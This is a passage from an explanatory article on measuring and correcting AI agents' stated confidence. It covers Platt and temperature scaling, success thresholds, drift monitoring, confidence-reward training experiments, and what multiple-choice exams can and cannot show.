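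If the agent's own confidence is no better than these alternatives, another signal may work. On 1,953 answers from seven models, an estimator built by Hayes and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the models' stated confidence. It averaged 0.814 on thirteen models whose answers it hadn't seen in training. These tests used questions, some with images, so they don't show how well the estimator would judge an agent's finished work.

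### How Platt scaling works

Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt introduced in 1999, turns a stated confidence c into a corrected one by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to known outcomes:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a × ln(c/(1 − c)) + b.

The constant b moves all the confidences up or down, and the constant a spreads them apart or squeezes them together. Fitting finds the values of a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

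Suppose an agent succeeds on 35% of the tasks where it states 0.9 confidence and 20% of those where it states 0.7. A curve with a = 0.57 and b = −1.87 fits both success rates.

| Stated confidence | Corrected confidence | Expected value of acting, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | −3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | −2.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | −0.6 |

Given the company's costs, the agent should act only when its corrected confidence is above 0.8. Its stated confidence must be about 0.997 to reach that threshold, so even 0.99 is too low. The correction curve is unreliable at such high values unless the agent has stated them on tasks with known outcomes.

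When its slope a is positive, Platt scaling keeps tasks in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the ranking. Shen proves that such a correction changes neither the risk-coverage curve nor AUROC. In Hayes and colleagues' tests, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034, but AUROC stayed at 0.610. The Brier score after scaling was 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

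Temperature scaling, the usual correction for option probabilities, is less suitable for agents that mostly fail because it can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other. Shen's smallest Gemma model answered 25.5% of the ARC questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.687. The best temperature lowered the ECE to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030 because its constant b can move a confidence below 0.5.

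### Fit on some tasks, test on others

A correction looks better than it is on the tasks used to fit it, as may have happened with the ECE of 0.01 for GPT-5.2-Codex's patch reviews. The user should set aside some tasks before fitting and measure the corrected confidence only on those. All attempts at the same task should stay together when the tasks are split, because otherwise the test includes tasks whose difficulty has already influenced the fit.

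Fitting two constants doesn't take many outcomes. Hayes and colleagues adjusted their estimator for four unfamiliar models using 100 labelled answers and tested it on the rest, over 25 random splits. The overall ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.076. When outcomes on the real tasks are scarce, training a calibrator on several other datasets together can also help, as it did for GPT-4.1 on GAIA.

The test should report results separately for different kinds of tasks, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. In the experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy, inferred from how often it handed decisions over, averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 points too high.

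### Set a threshold

With well-corrected confidence, the company in the example can simply act above 0.8. A user can also choose a threshold directly from past outcomes, without correcting the confidence at all. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the average cost of a threshold as

cost of an error × selective risk × coverage + cost of handing over × (1 − coverage).

Suppose a strict threshold accepts 40% of tasks and 10% of those fail, while a loose one accepts 80% and 20% of those fail. The agent hands over the tasks it doesn't accept. If the penalty is 4 for an error and 1 for a handover, the average penalty per task is 0.76 with the strict threshold and 0.84 with the loose one. If the penalty for an error is only 2, the loose threshold is better, because the averages are 0.68 with the strict threshold and 0.52 with the loose one.

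A confidence threshold may have worked on past tasks by chance. If the company fixes a threshold in advance and the agent then completes all of the first 14 tasks where its confidence is above it, the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate on such tasks is at least 80%. If the agent fails one task, the company needs 22 tasks in total to reach the same conclusion. If the observed success rate is 85%, it needs nearly 200. If the company tries many thresholds and keeps the best, it needs stronger evidence, because one of them may look good by chance.

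Shen applied this kind of guarantee, adjusted for trying many thresholds, to 22 combinations of model and question set. With 200 questions per combination for choosing the threshold, only three combinations qualified for a maximum error rate of 20%, and none for 10%. One of the three, Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, was wrong on only 8.1% of the test questions it answered, so with a small sample the method can reject a model that is good enough.

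### Watch for drift

These guarantees hold only while the tasks and the agent stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users' requests, the model, its tools and its refusal rules can all change after release. When monitoring detects a change, the operator can recalibrate, send more work to people or switch off the affected feature. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) weights some past attempts more than others when tools or requests have changed, and warns that the resulting threshold is fragile if it depends on too few attempts.

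*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of items with known answers and rerunning it whenever the model or its settings change. The user compares calibration before and after the change, and pauses or goes back to the old version if calibration has become much worse. A fixed set can't show that customers have started asking for different things, so the user also needs outcomes from recent tasks.

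*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that checked and corrected models predicting whether hospital patients with covid-19 would survive, at a time when treatments and patients were changing quickly. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration on the most recent 2,000 and updated a model if its error passed a set limit. The updated models always did better than the original ones.

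Agents usually produce fewer outcomes than this. If an agent should succeed on 85% of accepted tasks, a drop to 75% over 100 tasks is almost three standard errors and worth investigating. Over 25 tasks, the same drop is less than one and a half standard errors. The operator also learns nothing about tasks that the agent declines, so it makes sense to let the agent try a few of them when failure would do little harm.

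### Can training improve an agent's confidence?

In October 2026, Hathidara reported experiments that trained an agent's confidence directly on the outcomes of its tasks. At each step, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters chose an action and stated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. The agent made six attempts at each training task. Every step of an attempt got the attempt's final outcome as its label, with Y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure. The main reward for a confidence c was

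1 − (c − Y)²,

which is 1 minus the Brier penalty. If two of six attempts succeed, stating 0.33 earns an average of 0.78, while stating 0.9 earns 0.46. The agent also received rewards for completing the task and for giving its confidence in the right format, and an extra term discouraged it from always stating values near 0 or 1, or in some versions rewarded varied confidence.

The four versions of the training lowered ECE on new ALFWorld tasks from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. This drop depended on the confidence reward, since a control agent trained without it stayed at 0.43. The share of tasks completed remained at about 20%.

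Much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%. Training lowered that average to between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, so at best they did somewhat better than such an agent.

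The ranking also improved, but by less. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated two abilities that an ordinary AUROC combines. He compared the agent's average confidence across tasks to measure how well it distinguished hard tasks from easy ones. For the first three steps, this AUROC rose from 0.83 before training to between 0.85 and 0.90 after, but only the largest gain was statistically significant. He also compared the agent's confidence in successful and failed attempts at the same task to measure how well it identified failing attempts. That AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no significant improvement.

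In the text-based game TextWorld, the agent got better at recognising failing attempts during the first three steps, but not over whole attempts. Hathidara couldn't tell whether the confidence reward was responsible.

Another control compared the trained confidence with a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. The agents in this part of the study learned from recorded attempts instead of live ones.

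| | Trained confidence, AUROC | Step number and output length, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In two of the three environments, the formula predicted success better than the trained confidence did. The trained confidence still carried some information beyond step number and length. After Hathidara removed the part those two could explain, its AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with 0.48 to 0.53 before training. Without this control, training would have appeared to improve self-knowledge much more than it did.

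This kind of training requires access to the model's weights and tasks with known outcomes. A user of a commercial model is usually limited to correcting its stated confidence or training a separate estimator.

### What is a multiple-choice result still good for?

A multiple-choice exam can reveal problems quickly, before agent testing begins. Shen ran all eleven models on a laptop, and the slowest took about 2.6 seconds per question, so 1,000 questions would take about 43 minutes. With attempts lasting up to 15 minutes each, 1,000 agentic coding tasks could take 250 hours. If a model's stated confidence is 95% on nearly every exam question, whether its answer is right or wrong, its developer has a good reason to look for another confidence signal before running agent tests.

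An exam is also useful for comparing stages of training, because the questions and prompts can stay the same. A developer could run it after each stage to see where confidence starts to rise faster than accuracy, as it did for Mistral 7B when preference training began. The developer should compare average confidence and AUROC as well as ECE. In Shen's tests, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both question sets, so larger models had lower ECEs mainly because they were right more often. Gemma3-12B had an ECE of 0.068 on ARC, but its AUROC was 0.509, close to chance.

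Even a multiple-choice test that is easy to run needs to be checked for flaws. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right answer came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have got a perfect score. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

An agent's confidence has to be tested on its own tasks, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't show how often the agent will succeed on them when it states 0.9. A small test may be enough to rule out a bad agent. If an agent states 0.9 on 25 tasks and completes nine of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate runs from about 20% to 55%. Twenty-five tasks are far too few to fit a reliable correction, but this result is enough to show that the agent shouldn't act on a stated confidence of 0.9 when acting is worthwhile only above an 80% chance of success.
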